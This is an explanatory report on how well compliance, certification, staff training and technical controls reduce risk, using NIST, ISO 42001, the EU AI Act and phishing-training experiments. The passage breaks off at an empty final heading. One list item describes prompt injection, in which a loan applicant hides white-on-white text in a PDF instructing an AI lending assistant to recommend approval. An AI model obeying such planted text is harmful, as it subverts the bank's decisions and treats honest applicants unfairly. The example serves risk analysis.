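# Compliance and Technical Assurance in Corporate AI Risk Programs: What Reduces Risk

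## Awareness, compliance and technical assurance: what the terms mean

A corporate AI risk program is the set of rules, people and technical measures an organization uses to try to keep its AI systems from doing harm. It includes instruction and paperwork, such as staff courses, policies, risk assessments, audits and certificates. It also includes engineering, such as limits on what a system can read or do, tests before release and monitoring afterwards. Standards bodies and regulators call for both, and a company with a limited budget has to decide how much to spend on each.

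How much either kind of work reduces harm is an empirical question, and people in information security have been studying it for longer than people in AI. Companies install security controls, earn security certificates and train staff to spot fraudulent emails, and researchers have compared these efforts with clicks on such emails, breaches and insurance claims. The evidence about AI programs is more recent, and there is less of it. In both fields, much of the evidence shows only that an activity took place, such as how many staff finished a course, and not that risk fell.

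### A lending assistant and four ways it can do harm

Consider a bank that gives its loan officers an assistant built on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write text in reply to instructions. The assistant reads a customer's file, with its application form, bank statements, payslips and letters, and drafts a decision with reasons. A loan officer then sends the draft, changes it or throws it out. The arrangement can do harm in at least four ways:

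1. Wrong output. The assistant misreads a payslip or invents a missed payment, and the bank refuses a customer who would have repaid, or lends to one who can't.
2. Leaked data. One customer's details turn up in another customer's letter, or in a log that an outside vendor can read.
3. Hijacking by outside text. An applicant hides a line in a PDF, white letters on a white page, telling the assistant to recommend approval. This is prompt injection: text placed in material an AI system reads that makes the system follow an outsider's instructions.
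4. Uncritical reliance by staff. An officer with forty drafts to clear before lunch approves them without opening the files.

None of these four harms is unusual. In July 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal standards agency, published a profile of generative AI risks. *NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 + Generative AI Profile* lists twelve, including confabulation (confident false output), data privacy, information security and "human-AI configuration". These correspond fairly well to the four harms.

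The bank has to manage deployment risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm from an AI system in use, including its data, permissions and users. The same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a US bank regulator, has written a framework for its examiners that covers credit decisions among other uses. OCC (2026) observed that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. (Following an executive order of autumn 2026, the regulator writes "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence.) The lending assistant falls somewhere in between, because it only writes drafts, but those drafts lead to decisions about people's mortgages.

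### Six terms

Awareness training is meant to help staff recognize a risk or a rule and act accordingly. The bank might run a forty-minute course in which loan officers practise catching errors planted in drafts.

Compliance means meeting the stated requirements of a law, standard, contract or internal policy. If a bank's policy requires an officer to sign off on every draft, the bank complies as long as an officer signs off on each one, even if nobody reads the drafts.

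An attestation is an organization's own formal statement that it meets a requirement, as when the bank's chief risk officer signs a letter telling a business partner that officers review all AI-drafted decisions. A certification is an outside body's statement that an organization or system meets a standard. For example, an accredited auditor could certify that the way the bank manages AI meets the international standard ISO/IEC 42001.

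A technical control is a mechanism in a system that prevents, limits, detects or reverses a harmful action. For example, a permission rule can let the assistant open only the current applicant's file. The rule works whether or not the officer paid attention during the course.

Technical assurance is evidence from tests, measurements or analysis that a system or control behaves as claimed under stated conditions. If testers try 2,000 times to make the assistant open somebody else's file and the permission rule blocks every attempt, the bank has technical assurance about that rule, on that version of the software, against those attempts. Zero failures of the rule in 2,000 independent tries are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.15 percent (three divided by the number of tries, the usual 95 percent bound). This bound holds only if real attempts resemble the testers' attempts,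 and a determined attacker will look for methods the testers did not try.

Much of the literature uses the word "assurance" on its own more loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) borrows the term from business accounting for an evaluation of both a system's results and the process by which people built it, using interviews as well as data analysis. The paper contrasts this with an audit, which it describes as looking mainly at results and mostly after deployment. The OCC also uses "Assurance" as a heading for evidence that controls keep working, and groups testing under it with documentation, vendor risk and internal audit. A bank that tells its examiner it has "assurance" may therefore mean test results or well-kept documentation.

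### From a written requirement to less harm

If a written rule reduces harm, it does so through a series of steps. The table shows each step for one of the bank's rules.

| Step | At the bank | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | Policy: the assistant may read only the current applicant's file | The text itself, and some reason to think the risk is real |
| Activity | Engineers set the permissions; officers take a course on the policy | Dated records of configuration changes and course completions |
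| Working control | Requests for other customers' files fail | Tests on the live system, including deliberate attempts to get round the rule |
| Changed failure rate | Fewer sessions expose another customer's data | Exposures per thousand sessions, with and without the control |
| Fewer or smaller harms | Fewer customers suffer fraud; the bank pays out less | Losses, complaints and claims, set against a credible estimate of what would have happened anyway |

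Any of these steps can succeed without leading to the next. Engineers may set the permission in the test environment and forget the live one, so the activity took place but the control doesn't exist. The control may work perfectly while the failure rate doesn't change, because most leaks came from officers pasting text into emails. Or the failure rate may drop with little change in harm, because the leaks that stopped were the trivial ones.

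Evidence also gets harder to collect further down the table. Completion records are easy to collect, but showing that the failure rate changed requires a fair comparison. If careful banks are the ones that buy certificates, for example, certified banks will have fewer incidents even if the certificate does nothing. Serious harms are also rare, so a single company may wait years before it has enough data to draw conclusions.

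An example with invented figures shows why the last two steps need separate evidence. If the assistant drafts 10,000 decisions a month and gets 1 percent wrong, it produces 100 bad drafts. Officers catch 60 percent of those, so 40 bad decisions reach customers. A course that raises the catch rate to 70 percent would cut that number to 30. A better model that halves the error rate would cut it from 40 to 20, provided officers keep checking as before. But officers who see fewer errors may well check less. If their catch rate falls to 40 percent, 30 of the 50 bad drafts reach customers, halving the better model's benefit. A test of the model alone would not detect the fall in the catch rate.

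Researchers acknowledge that little is known about whether good process leads to good results. Kim and colleagues tried their assurance method on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing-assistance tool in a public agency, and interviewed six experts about it. They found early signs that the method identifies real problems. They did not test whether a better process causes better outcomes, but treated this as a widely accepted premise and noted that validating it would require long-running studies across several domains. Organizations that rely on this premise are making a reasonable but unproven assumption.

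### What NIST, ISO and the EU ask organizations to do

An AI risk framework is a structured set of activities for finding, measuring and managing AI risks. NIST released the best-known American framework, which is voluntary, in January 2023 and is now revising it, according to the agency's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the framework's activities into four functions. Under Govern, an organization sets policies, assigns responsibility and trains people. Under Map, it works out what a system is for, who will use it and whom it could hurt. Under Measure, it tests and monitors the system. Under Manage, it responds to the risks it has found, which includes deciding whether to deploy the system at all.

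The functions are divided into 72 subcategories, each describing a desired outcome in a sentence or two. Judging by their wording, 37 call for something to be documented, including 15 of the 18 in Map. Under Map, the bank would record the assistant's intended purpose, its knowledge limits, the likely costs of its errors and the arrangements for human oversight. Govern 2.2 is devoted to staff training.

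Only three subcategories call for a demonstration about the system, and they are the ones closest to technical assurance:

- Measure 2.3: performance, under conditions similar to those of deployment.
- Measure 2.5: validity and reliability.
- Measure 2.6: safety, with residual risk (the risk that remains after controls are in place) inside the organization's tolerance, and an ability to fail safely.

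The count makes the framework look more bureaucratic than it is, because many of the 37 items call for practical work as well as documentation. Under Measure 2.7, for example, the organization evaluates the system's security and documents the result. In the accompanying Playbook, NIST also suggests collecting bug rates, response times and repair times, which at least measure failure.

Still, NIST says the actions "do not constitute a checklist" and expects some organizations to select among the subcategories. A bank could write all the Map documents, skip Measure 2.6, and truthfully report that it uses the framework.

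The coming revision may do little to change this. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, according to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023). Unless the agency goes further, those deletions would affect Govern 3, on workforce diversity, but not the testing provisions. NIST has also retitled its AI topic page *Super intelligence* (2017), but the framework still appears there under its old name.

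Organizations can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) compares it with the NIST framework and EU law. The standard sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning an organization's policies, responsibilities and procedures for AI, not a piece of software. Clauses 4 to 10 follow the plan-do-check-act cycle used in other ISO standards, and an annex lists 38 controls under nine objectives. The organization must assess its AI risks and, where a system could seriously affect people, its impact on them. A certificate typically lasts three years, with a surveillance audit each year.

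The certificate covers the organization's processes, as Dhiman stresses, and the standard leaves the definition of which risks are too high to context, contract or law. So a certified bank has satisfied an auditor that it has a working procedure for judging tools like the lending assistant. A customer can't learn from the certificate how often the assistant gets a payslip wrong.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is binding law, and its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, a group that includes AI for credit assessment. The risk-management duty is in Article 9, whose current wording, consolidated as at 27 July 2026, is in the European Commission's *Article 9*. The provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, so the bank itself if it builds its own assistant) must run a documented process over the system's whole life. The process has four parts:

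- identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights;
- estimate them, allowing for foreseeable misuse;
- look again in the light of data from monitoring after release;
- adopt measures against them.

The European Commission text puts those measures in a rough order. Design comes first and should eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible. Controls then deal with the risks that design cannot eliminate. Information for the deployer (the organization that uses the system) comes last, along with training "where appropriate". For the hidden line in the PDF, this would mean first building the assistant so that text in a customer's file cannot steer it, then adding a filter for whatever still gets through, and only then warning the loan officers.

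Article 9 also requires providers to test the system before it goes on the market, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". For the assistant, the threshold might be a wrong-draft rate below 1 percent on files like the bank's own, set before anyone sees the results. This requirement is much firmer than anything in the NIST text, but the Act lets the provider choose a threshold appropriate to the system's purpose. The remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable", which gives whoever judges it wide discretion.

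Other articles require documents. The European Union's amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), kept the requirement for a technical file demonstrating a high-risk system's compliance, but lets smaller companies fill in a simplified form. It also provides for a questionnaire template, possibly with an automated tool, to help deployers with their fundamental-rights impact assessments. (The Act's separate duty on staff AI literacy also remains, in a softer version.) Providers must still keep a monitoring system and plan after release. The Commission's deadline for guidance on these plans is September 2, 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

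Hardly any of this binds the bank yet. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed the duties for stand-alone systems to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses covered by the postponement. The European Union said it postponed the duties because technical standards and national arrangements for checking conformity were late. In the United States, the OCC's framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026).

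Some of these provisions involve both compliance and technical assurance. Once Article 9 applies, providers will have to run tests to comply with it, so the legal duty will produce technical evidence. Technical controls also depend on people. Under Manage 2.4 of the NIST framework, an organization needs a mechanism for switching off a misbehaving system and staff who know they are responsible for using it. Somebody also has to notice when permission rules become outdated as employees change roles and vendors update software. The bank's software can block a letter until an officer clicks "approve", but how well this technical control works depends on whether the officer had the time and training to read the file.

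## Does security awareness training prevent successful attacks?

The course for loan officers is based on the assumption that training changes how people behave at work. Employers make the same assumption when they train staff to resist phishing, and researchers have tested it in that setting.

In a phishing email, an attacker poses as a colleague, a bank or a delivery firm and tries to get the reader to click a link, open an attachment or type in a password. Employers train staff against phishing in two main ways. One is an annual awareness course, usually compulsory and online, with videos and a quiz. The other is embedded phishing training, in which the employer sends its own staff a fake phishing email and anyone who falls for it lands on a page that explains the mistake.

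Embedded training is unusually easy to study. The software that sends the fake emails also records who clicked, and an employer can randomly choose which clickers see the teaching page. Researchers have therefore run randomized experiments on thousands of people at their normal jobs, which is good evidence by the standards of corporate risk programs. But the outcome measured is nearly always a click on a fake email or a password typed into a fake page, and none of the experiments below counted real breaches.

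### Eight months at UC San Diego Health

The largest of these experiments took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed the results for 19,789 full-time employees, including doctors, nurses, accountants and IT staff. Each employee received a fake phishing email about once a month for eight months. The emails used ten lures, such as a new dress code or a traffic ticket, and employees failed if they clicked the link.

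The hospital system assigned everyone at random to one of five groups of about 3,950 people. The groups differed in what a person saw after clicking:

- Control: an error page that didn't mention phishing.
- Generic static: a page of tips on avoiding phishing.
- Generic interactive: a question-and-answer exercise about a sample phishing email.
- Contextual static: the page of tips, rewritten around the email the person had just clicked, with its warning signs highlighted.
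- Contextual interactive: the exercise, rewritten in the same way.

The order of the lures also varied within each group, so that a low click rate on an easily spotted email late in the year wouldn't be mistaken for learning. The table shows the percentage of recipients who clicked.

| Lure | Control group | Four training groups, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6 | 1.5–2.4 |
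| Problem with login account | 3.4 | 1.0–1.3 |
| Open enrollment for benefits | 9.0 | 6.7–7.0 |
| Shared Microsoft document | 9.6 | 6.4–7.5 |
| OneDrive medical document | 9.9 | 8.5–9.4 |
| Docusign document | 11.1 | 9.8–10.2 |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7 | 8.3–9.3 |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4 | 16.4–20.1 |
| Dress code | 30.0 | 26.9–27.4 |
| Vacation policy | 31.0 | 29.9–32.0 |

Averaged over the ten lures, the training groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. Ho and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures. It gave an odds ratio of 0.905, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.863 to 0.950. This means the odds of clicking (the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking) were about 9.5 percent lower for someone in a training group. The difference is small, though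 chance is very unlikely to explain it. If anything, 1.7 points overstates the difference, because an odds ratio of 0.905 would lower the control group's average failure rate of 13.8 percent by only about 1.1 points.

The lure, which the attacker chooses, affected click rates far more than the training did. Across all groups, 1.8 percent of recipients clicked on the password reset lure and 30.8 percent clicked on the vacation policy lure.

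Training did so little partly because only people who clicked on a fake email saw a lesson, and in a typical month about 90 percent of recipients didn't click. Many of them were still vulnerable. By the eighth month, 56 percent of all employees had clicked at least once, and hundreds who had avoided seven fake emails fell for the last one.

More than half of the sessions in which people reached the lesson ended within ten seconds, and more than three quarters ended within a minute. Depending on the format, 37 to 51 percent of sessions had a recorded viewing time of zero seconds, though software that blocks scripts may account for some of these. Employees pressed the button to mark the lesson complete in 24 percent of sessions, with rates ranging from 15.6 percent for the generic exercise to 32.6 percent for the generic page of tips. Boredom with repeated lessons doesn't seem to explain the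 low completion rate, because people completed 23 percent of first lessons and 24 percent of later ones.

The 1.7 points therefore measure what an employer gets by running such a program for its whole workforce, including the people who ignore it. An employer needs that number to decide whether to pay for the program, but it doesn't show how much a careful reader would learn, which someone trying to design a better lesson would want to know.

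### The people who finished the exercise

One result from San Diego looks much more favorable to training. Among employees in the two interactive groups, those who had completed at least one exercise had 19 percent lower odds of failing a later test than those who had been sent to an exercise but never finished one (odds ratio 0.809, interval 0.730 to 0.896). This comparison doesn't by itself show that getting everybody to finish would produce the same benefit.

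But the hospital system randomized only which group people were in, and they chose for themselves whether to answer the questions or close the tab. Someone who works through a security quiz they could dismiss with one click is probably also more careful than average with email, and might have clicked on fewer phishing links even without the lesson. Random assignment makes the interactive groups comparable with the control group, but it doesn't make the people who finished comparable with those who quit.

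Ho and colleagues argue that if the 19 percent only reflected careful people being more likely to finish, then people who finished the static pages should also have done better than those who didn't. They did not (odds ratio 1.059, interval 0.978 to 1.146). This is a fair point but not conclusive, because the two formats may have selected different sorts of people. Employees finished a static page by scrolling to the bottom and pressing a button, while the exercise required them to answer every question. Ho and colleagues themselves leave the question open.

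Selection can also make training look harmful. Each additional static lesson that an employee completed was associated with 18.5 percent higher odds of failing a later test. The lessons may have caused this increase, but employees could complete several lessons only by failing several tests. Although the model adjusted for the number of past failures, it may not have accounted for everything that makes a person likely to click.

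### Time since the annual course

UC San Diego Health also requires every employee to take an online security course each year that focuses heavily on phishing. Since everyone had to take it, there was no untrained group to compare with, so Ho and colleagues looked at how long ago each person had last completed it. Earlier studies had found that people's scores on security quizzes rise after training and fall back within months. If the course protected people, those who had just taken it should have clicked on phishing links less often than those who had taken it ten months earlier.

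The time since an employee took the course had practically no relationship to the odds of failing (odds ratio 0.998 for each additional 30 days, interval 0.996 to 1.000). Employees who were overdue by the hospital's own rules failed about as often as those who had finished within the past month. On average, 84 percent of staff were up to date, which would look respectable in a compliance report.

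This finding is observational, so it is weaker than the randomized one. However, the date of the course depended largely on when someone was hired, which has little to do with how careful they are. The reasoning still depends on the assumption that any benefit fades, because a course with a permanent benefit would produce the same flat line.

### Three other experiments, and the idea of a reminder

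An earlier study than San Diego's was also disappointing. In *Going Spear Phishing* (2014), Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues sent three fake emails over seven months of 2011 to 1,359 employees of an organization based in Washington, DC. Sixty percent clicked on the first. Of those people, 34 percent of the trained group and 36 percent of the control group clicked on the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. But that control group had only 173 people, which made the margin of error about eight points either way, so the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one in San Diego.

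According to complaints to the help desk, several employees mistook the training page for part of the attack and closed it immediately. One shut down the browser from the task manager and asked what to do next, which is a sensible reaction to a strange page that appears after a mistaken click.

In a much bigger experiment, training seems to have made things worse. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company of more than 56,000 people, which sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Half of the employees were sent to a training page if they fell for an email, and the other half were not. The half with training clicked 3,593 times and the half without clicked 3,087 times, or on roughly 6.1 percent of emails against 5.2 percent. The gap was wider for dangerous actions, such as entering a password or enabling macros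 in an attachment, which the half with training took 2,730 times and the half without took 2,155 times.

Lain and colleagues suspected that a false sense of security was the cause. In a follow-up questionnaire, 43 percent of those who remembered the training page agreed that seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40 percent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is little more than a plausible guess.

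The same experiment also tested a simple technical measure, a warning banner on top of the fake emails, which the company showed to two thirds of the participants, chosen at random. People without a banner clicked 3,964 times, people with a short banner 1,427 times, and people with a longer one that listed reasons for suspicion 1,289 times. A banner cut clicks by about two thirds, while the training page did not reduce them at all. This comparison somewhat overstates the banner's benefit, because the company didn't put banners on genuine emails that looked suspicious, and some employees may have worked out that a banner meant a test. In normal use, with false alarms, people would probably pay less attention to it.

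In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues tested which part of embedded training, if any, is effective. They sent 4,554 employees of a Swiss company three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. Some of those who entered their credentials went to the usual training page. Others got no lesson but received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. The control group received no follow-up.

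Training did not significantly reduce repeat clicks, but it did reduce repeat entry of credentials. The warning alone reduced both. Among people who had fallen for at least one email, 7.9 percent of the control group (about ten people) fell for all three, against 0.7 percent of the training group (one person) and 1.5 percent of those who got only the warning (two people). The large differences in percentages therefore reflect a small number of people.

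If a warning without advice works about as well as a lesson, the advice probably isn't what helps. Lain and colleagues concluded that any benefit of embedded training comes from reminding people that phishing exists. Interviews with 25 employees were consistent with this. Most had closed the training page as soon as they understood they had failed a test. The few who read it said they already knew everything in it, although they had fallen for every email in the study. They had been busy or had been clicking through a full inbox without thinking. However, the experiment can't separate the effect of a reminder from that of a threat, because the warning email contained both.

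The company tried some variations too:

- Sending the lesson the next morning worked as well as showing it immediately.
- A promised box of chocolates for reporting a phishing email changed neither reporting nor clicking.
- Compulsory training after a second failure brought no measurable benefit over voluntary training or none. The comparison involved only people who had already failed twice, so the numbers were small.

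That last variation came closest of these experiments to testing whether the 19 percent result from San Diego would still appear if everyone had to finish the lesson, and its outcome isn't encouraging.

If training works as a reminder, that may partly explain the conflicting results. Caputo and colleagues told their control group that they had clicked on a phishing email, so untrained employees got a reminder too. In the 15-month experiment, the emails arrived about two months apart on average, perhaps long enough for a reminder to wear off. In San Diego they came monthly and the benefit was small, while in the six-week experiment they came close together and the benefit was larger. But this explanation came after the results, and it doesn't account for trained employees doing worse than untrained ones.

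### Why an employer's own click records mislead

Most employers judge whether training is working from records of who clicked on which fake email, rather than by running experiments. These records are hard to interpret because clicking, the behavior employers want to reduce, also triggers the training, so the trained employees are by design the ones who click.

If only employees who click on a simulated phishing email receive a lesson, comparing their later click rate with their colleagues' rate or with their own earlier rate can't show whether the lesson works. Suppose a company has 100 employees who click on a third of all phishing emails and 900 who click on 5 percent, and the lesson has no effect. The first simulated email catches about 33 of the first group and 45 of the second, and all 78 receive the lesson. A month later, about 13 of those 78 (17 percent) click on the next email, as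 do about 65 of the 922 who received no lesson (7 percent). The lesson would appear to more than double the click rate if trained employees were compared with their colleagues, but to cut it from 100 to 17 percent if they were compared with their own earlier record.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits*, analyzed 192,840 observations of 19,341 faculty and staff at a large research university, from 17 campaigns between 2016 and 2020. Everyone who clicked saw a teaching page. Of the people who clicked in one campaign, 20.0 percent clicked in the next one they received, compared with 9.3 percent of those who hadn't clicked.

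Estimates from the same records varied widely with the statistical method. In a plain regression, a click and the lesson that followed appeared to raise the chance of clicking next time by 11.6 percentage points. In a standard method that compares each employee with his or her own average, they appeared to lower it by 8.8 points. The second method has a known bias when each person's history is short, and employees here averaged only about ten emails, so its estimate doesn't prove that the lessons work.

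Hydari and colleagues then corrected for lasting differences in how prone employees are to click, and for the way an employee's past clicks and reports affect both the training they get and what they do later. After these corrections, a click raised the chance of the next click by an estimated 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The low figure comes from a model that corrects only for lasting differences between employees, while the model behind the high figure also reweights the data for each employee's history but may not completely remove those differences. If the low figure is right, 85 to 90 percent of the apparent tendency to click again reflects lasting differences between employees rather than the effect of the last click.

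Every clicker saw a training page, so the difference of 1.4 to 7.1 points is between people who clicked and saw the page and people who did not click. These records can't establish that training backfires, because they don't show what clickers would have done without the page. Hydari and colleagues lean towards the view that a friendly page with no consequences emboldens people, and note that clickers who spent at least 20 seconds on it were slightly more likely to click again than those who left within ten. But clickers chose how long to stay, as they did in San Diego, so this difference may reflect who stayed rather than the effect of the page.

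Their most useful lead is the design of the page. When the page included a clear prompt to report such emails, along with either an emotional message or an explanation of the mental shortcut the email had exploited, the effect of a past click shrank from about 6.2 points to about 0.1. The university didn't assign these designs at random, and the emotional pages followed only emails that played on curiosity, so only an experiment could show whether the design was responsible.

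### What can be said for training

The oldest evidence in favour comes from tests of knowledge. According to Ho and colleagues' review, people who have had awareness training score higher on security quizzes and are better at telling phishing emails from real ones when shown a mix of both. The gains faded after one month in one study and after four or five months in others. People in a phishing study also know that they should be looking for phishing. By contrast, the employees Lain and colleagues interviewed knew the warning signs but weren't thinking about them.

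*The Utility of Information Security Training and Education on Cybersecurity Incidents* (Kweon, Lee and colleagues, 2021) found that, among 7,089 organizations in Korea, those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. This result has an advantage over the evidence above because it concerns incidents rather than clicks on fake emails. But organizations that give their staff more training are also likely to have better software, more security staff and more interested managers, which could also reduce incidents. Correlations between training and insurance claims have the same weakness.

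*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports a favourable result. The study followed more than 1,300 employees in 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company through 2024. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short lesson before going back to regular work. Unsafe actions fell from 8.5 percent of emails in January to an average of 4.2 percent in the last quarter.

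Compulsory lessons might conceivably halve the failure rate, but that would be a far bigger effect than any in the randomized experiments. The company had no untrained group for comparison, and its 31 email templates ranged from two that fooled nobody to one that fooled 36 percent of its recipients. Spreading the templates over 30 groups of employees partly evens out these differences, but the later emails could still have been easier to spot. For example, a Black Friday offer, presumably sent late in the year, fooled 1.6 percent of its recipients.

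Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70 percent of the people who fell for one email never fell for another, and they credit the immediate feedback. That share would not be surprising even if the feedback had no effect. Each employee received about ten emails over the year, and 5.1 percent of emails led to an unsafe action. If every employee had a 5.1 percent chance of falling for each email and learned nothing, about 78 percent of those who fell once would not fall again.

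Another recent trial is too small to provide much evidence. *Cognitive Dissonance–Based Priming Intervention* (Yeng, 2026) describes a test at a large Norwegian hospital of a short message, shown in a questionnaire before staff received a fake phishing email. The message was meant to make them notice the conflict between what they believe about phishing and what they do. Of the 32 people who saw the message, 44 percent clicked, compared with 65 percent of the 34 who got the questionnaire without it. The study's main statistical test found no significant difference.

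The best argument for involving staff may be that they can report attacks quickly, rather than that they click less. In the 15-month experiment, the company added a button to its email program for reporting suspicious messages. About 10 percent of the reports on a fake email arrived within five minutes of delivery, and 30 to 40 percent within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimated that if an attack reached 100 people in a company of 1,000, between 8 and 25 of them would report it, and the first report would very probably come within five minutes. That gives the security team a chance to block the link before most people have opened the email.

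Employees also kept reporting suspicious emails throughout the 15 months. About 68 percent of their reports were correct, or 79 percent if reports of spam count as correct. Automatic scanning handled most reports, so the IT department had to check only about 1.5 emails a day by hand.

A single employee who reports an attack can protect many who would have clicked, so a program that raised reporting could be worthwhile even if it did not change the click rate. It is much less clear whether training raises reporting. Ho and colleagues did not study this. Hydari and colleagues found that clicking on a fake email and seeing the page that followed raised the chance of reporting the next one by about 0.8 percentage points, at a university where staff reported 5.6 percent of fake emails. The 15-month experiment mainly supports giving people an easy way to report emails with a button and telling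 them when their reports were right.

### One click among twenty recipients

A cut of 1.7 percentage points in the click rate can still leave an attacker likely to get at least one click. Suppose an attacker emails 20 employees, each of whom has a 10 percent chance of clicking, independently of the others. The chance that nobody clicks is 0.9^20, or about 12 percent, so the attacker gets at least one click about 88 percent of the time. If training cuts each person's chance to 8.3 percent, that figure falls to about 82 percent.

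The click rate would have to fall to 3.4 percent to bring that down to 50 percent, and to about 0.5 percent to bring it down to 10 percent. No group in San Diego had a click rate that low on any lure, even the least effective one.

This count treats the first click as the whole loss, which understates the value of training if harm grows with the number of clicks. Training lowers the expected number of clicks from 2 to 1.66, so if each one leads to a stolen mailbox that takes a day to clean up, the company saves 17 percent of the cost. That might well pay for a cheap program. Counting only the first click makes sense where one compromised account gives an attacker access to the whole network.

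After clicking on a phishing email, the victim usually still has to do something else, such as type in a password, before the attack can succeed. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, staff clicked on 12.5 percent of fake emails but submitted credentials in response to only 3.0 percent of those that asked for them. In the 15-month experiment, by contrast, 73 percent of clicks led to a dangerous action. Even a stolen password may be useless if the login also requires a code or a hardware key.

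Simulations also bypass defences that might have blocked real emails of the same quality. UC San Diego Health had to set its email system to let the fake messages through, and at the Norwegian hospital the spam filter caught the test email until the provider made an exception for it. However, the large experiments mostly imitated mass mailings, such as a notice about vacation policy, and an attacker who has studied one particular accountant could write a more convincing email.

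Ho and colleagues think technical measures are likely to be the better investment for an organization with limited money. They suggest hardware keys for logging in and password managers that fill in passwords only on the correct website. Both would still work after an employee had clicked a phishing link, though the San Diego experiment tested neither.

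## Do security compliance and certification reduce breaches?

Organizations often install protections such as hardware keys because an outside body requires them. US federal law sets minimum security rules for hospitals, card companies impose a standard on the shops that take their cards, and some British government contracts go only to suppliers with a security certificate. The evidence on these requirements is harder to interpret than the San Diego experiment because nobody imposes them at random. Researchers have to compare organizations that comply with organizations that don't, and the two groups usually differ in other ways.

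### Why better-protected organizations can have more incidents

Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, analyzed an official survey of Israeli businesses from 2020 and 2021. In a plain regression on 993 firms, each additional security control went with a 2.3-point higher chance that the firm had had to deal with a cyber attack in the past year. Antivirus software and strong passwords probably don't cause attacks. Other explanations are more likely:

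- Targets differ. A large firm with a web shop and a lot of customer data attracts more attackers, and it also buys more security.
- Breaches lead to spending. A firm that has just had an incident installs controls afterwards, so the incident explains the controls.
- Better detection reveals more. A firm that monitors its network finds intrusions that a careless firm never learns about.

When careful organizations are the ones that seek certificates, the opposite bias appears, and certification looks more effective than it is. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified organizations can therefore be wrong in either direction, and more data of the same kind won't fix it.

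Researchers deal with this problem in two main ways. The first, difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose that hospitals that sign up to a standard go from 4 breaches per 100 hospitals a year to 3, while other hospitals go from 2 to 2.5. The first group still has more breaches, but its rate fell by 1 while the other group's rose by 0.5, so the standard's estimated effect is a reduction of 1.5. This estimate is right only if the two groups' rates would have changed by the same amount without the standard. It would be wrong if, say, hospitals tended to sign up in the year they hired a better head of security.

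The other method uses an instrumental variable, a factor that pushes some organizations towards more security and has no other connection with breaches. A quirk in a state law might qualify. If the push leads firms to add two controls on average, and their breach rate is four percentage points lower than that of firms without the push, the estimated effect is a reduction of two points per control. This estimate is too high if the push also reduces breaches in some other way, and the data usually can't show whether it does.

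### Compliance and attestation in US hospitals

Much of the research concerns US hospitals, because an industry database records which security software each hospital uses and many of their breaches become public. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013) studied 243 hospitals. It estimated the effect of compliance on breaches and the effect of breaches on compliance together, to avoid mistaking one for the other.

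Compliance significantly improved actual security in hospitals with immature security operations, but made no difference in those with mature ones, although a breach there did reduce compliance. This makes sense if the requirements mostly cover things that a well-run organization already does. A small clinic that has never reviewed who can log in to its records will learn something from a rule requiring that review, but a large hospital with a security team probably won't.

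However, Kwon and Johnson measured "perceived compliance", which is the hospital's own opinion of its compliance. Someone who has just dealt with a breach may well rate the hospital's compliance lower, even if its practices haven't changed. That could explain some of the effect of breaches on compliance in mature hospitals. It is less of a problem for the finding that breaches did not affect compliance in immature hospitals.

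Federal policy later supplied a test of attestation. The HITECH Act of 2009 offered hospitals money to adopt electronic health records, and hospitals attested that they were making "meaningful use" of them. The program was also meant to get hospitals to protect patient data. A difference-in-differences comparison between hospitals that attested to the first stage and similar hospitals that did not gave a different result for each type of breach:

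| Type of breach | Short term | Later |
|---|---|---|
| External, such as hacking | Fewer | No further improvement in the following year |
| Internal, accidental | More | Fewer |
| Internal, malicious | No link | No link |

The early rise in accidental breaches has at least two plausible causes. Staff may have made mistakes while learning a new records system, or the new system may have recorded mistakes that went unnoticed in paper files. In the second case, the rise would reflect an improvement in detection. An auditor who checked after a few months would also have reached a different conclusion about accidental breaches than one who waited longer.

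These results reflect everything a hospital did around the time it attested, which usually included work on its records system, so they can't show that a signed statement would have had any effect without that work. It is not surprising that attestation had no link with breaches by malicious insiders, since a dishonest clerk with a valid login can misuse an electronic record that meets every requirement.

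### Two classes of hospital, inferred from their breaches

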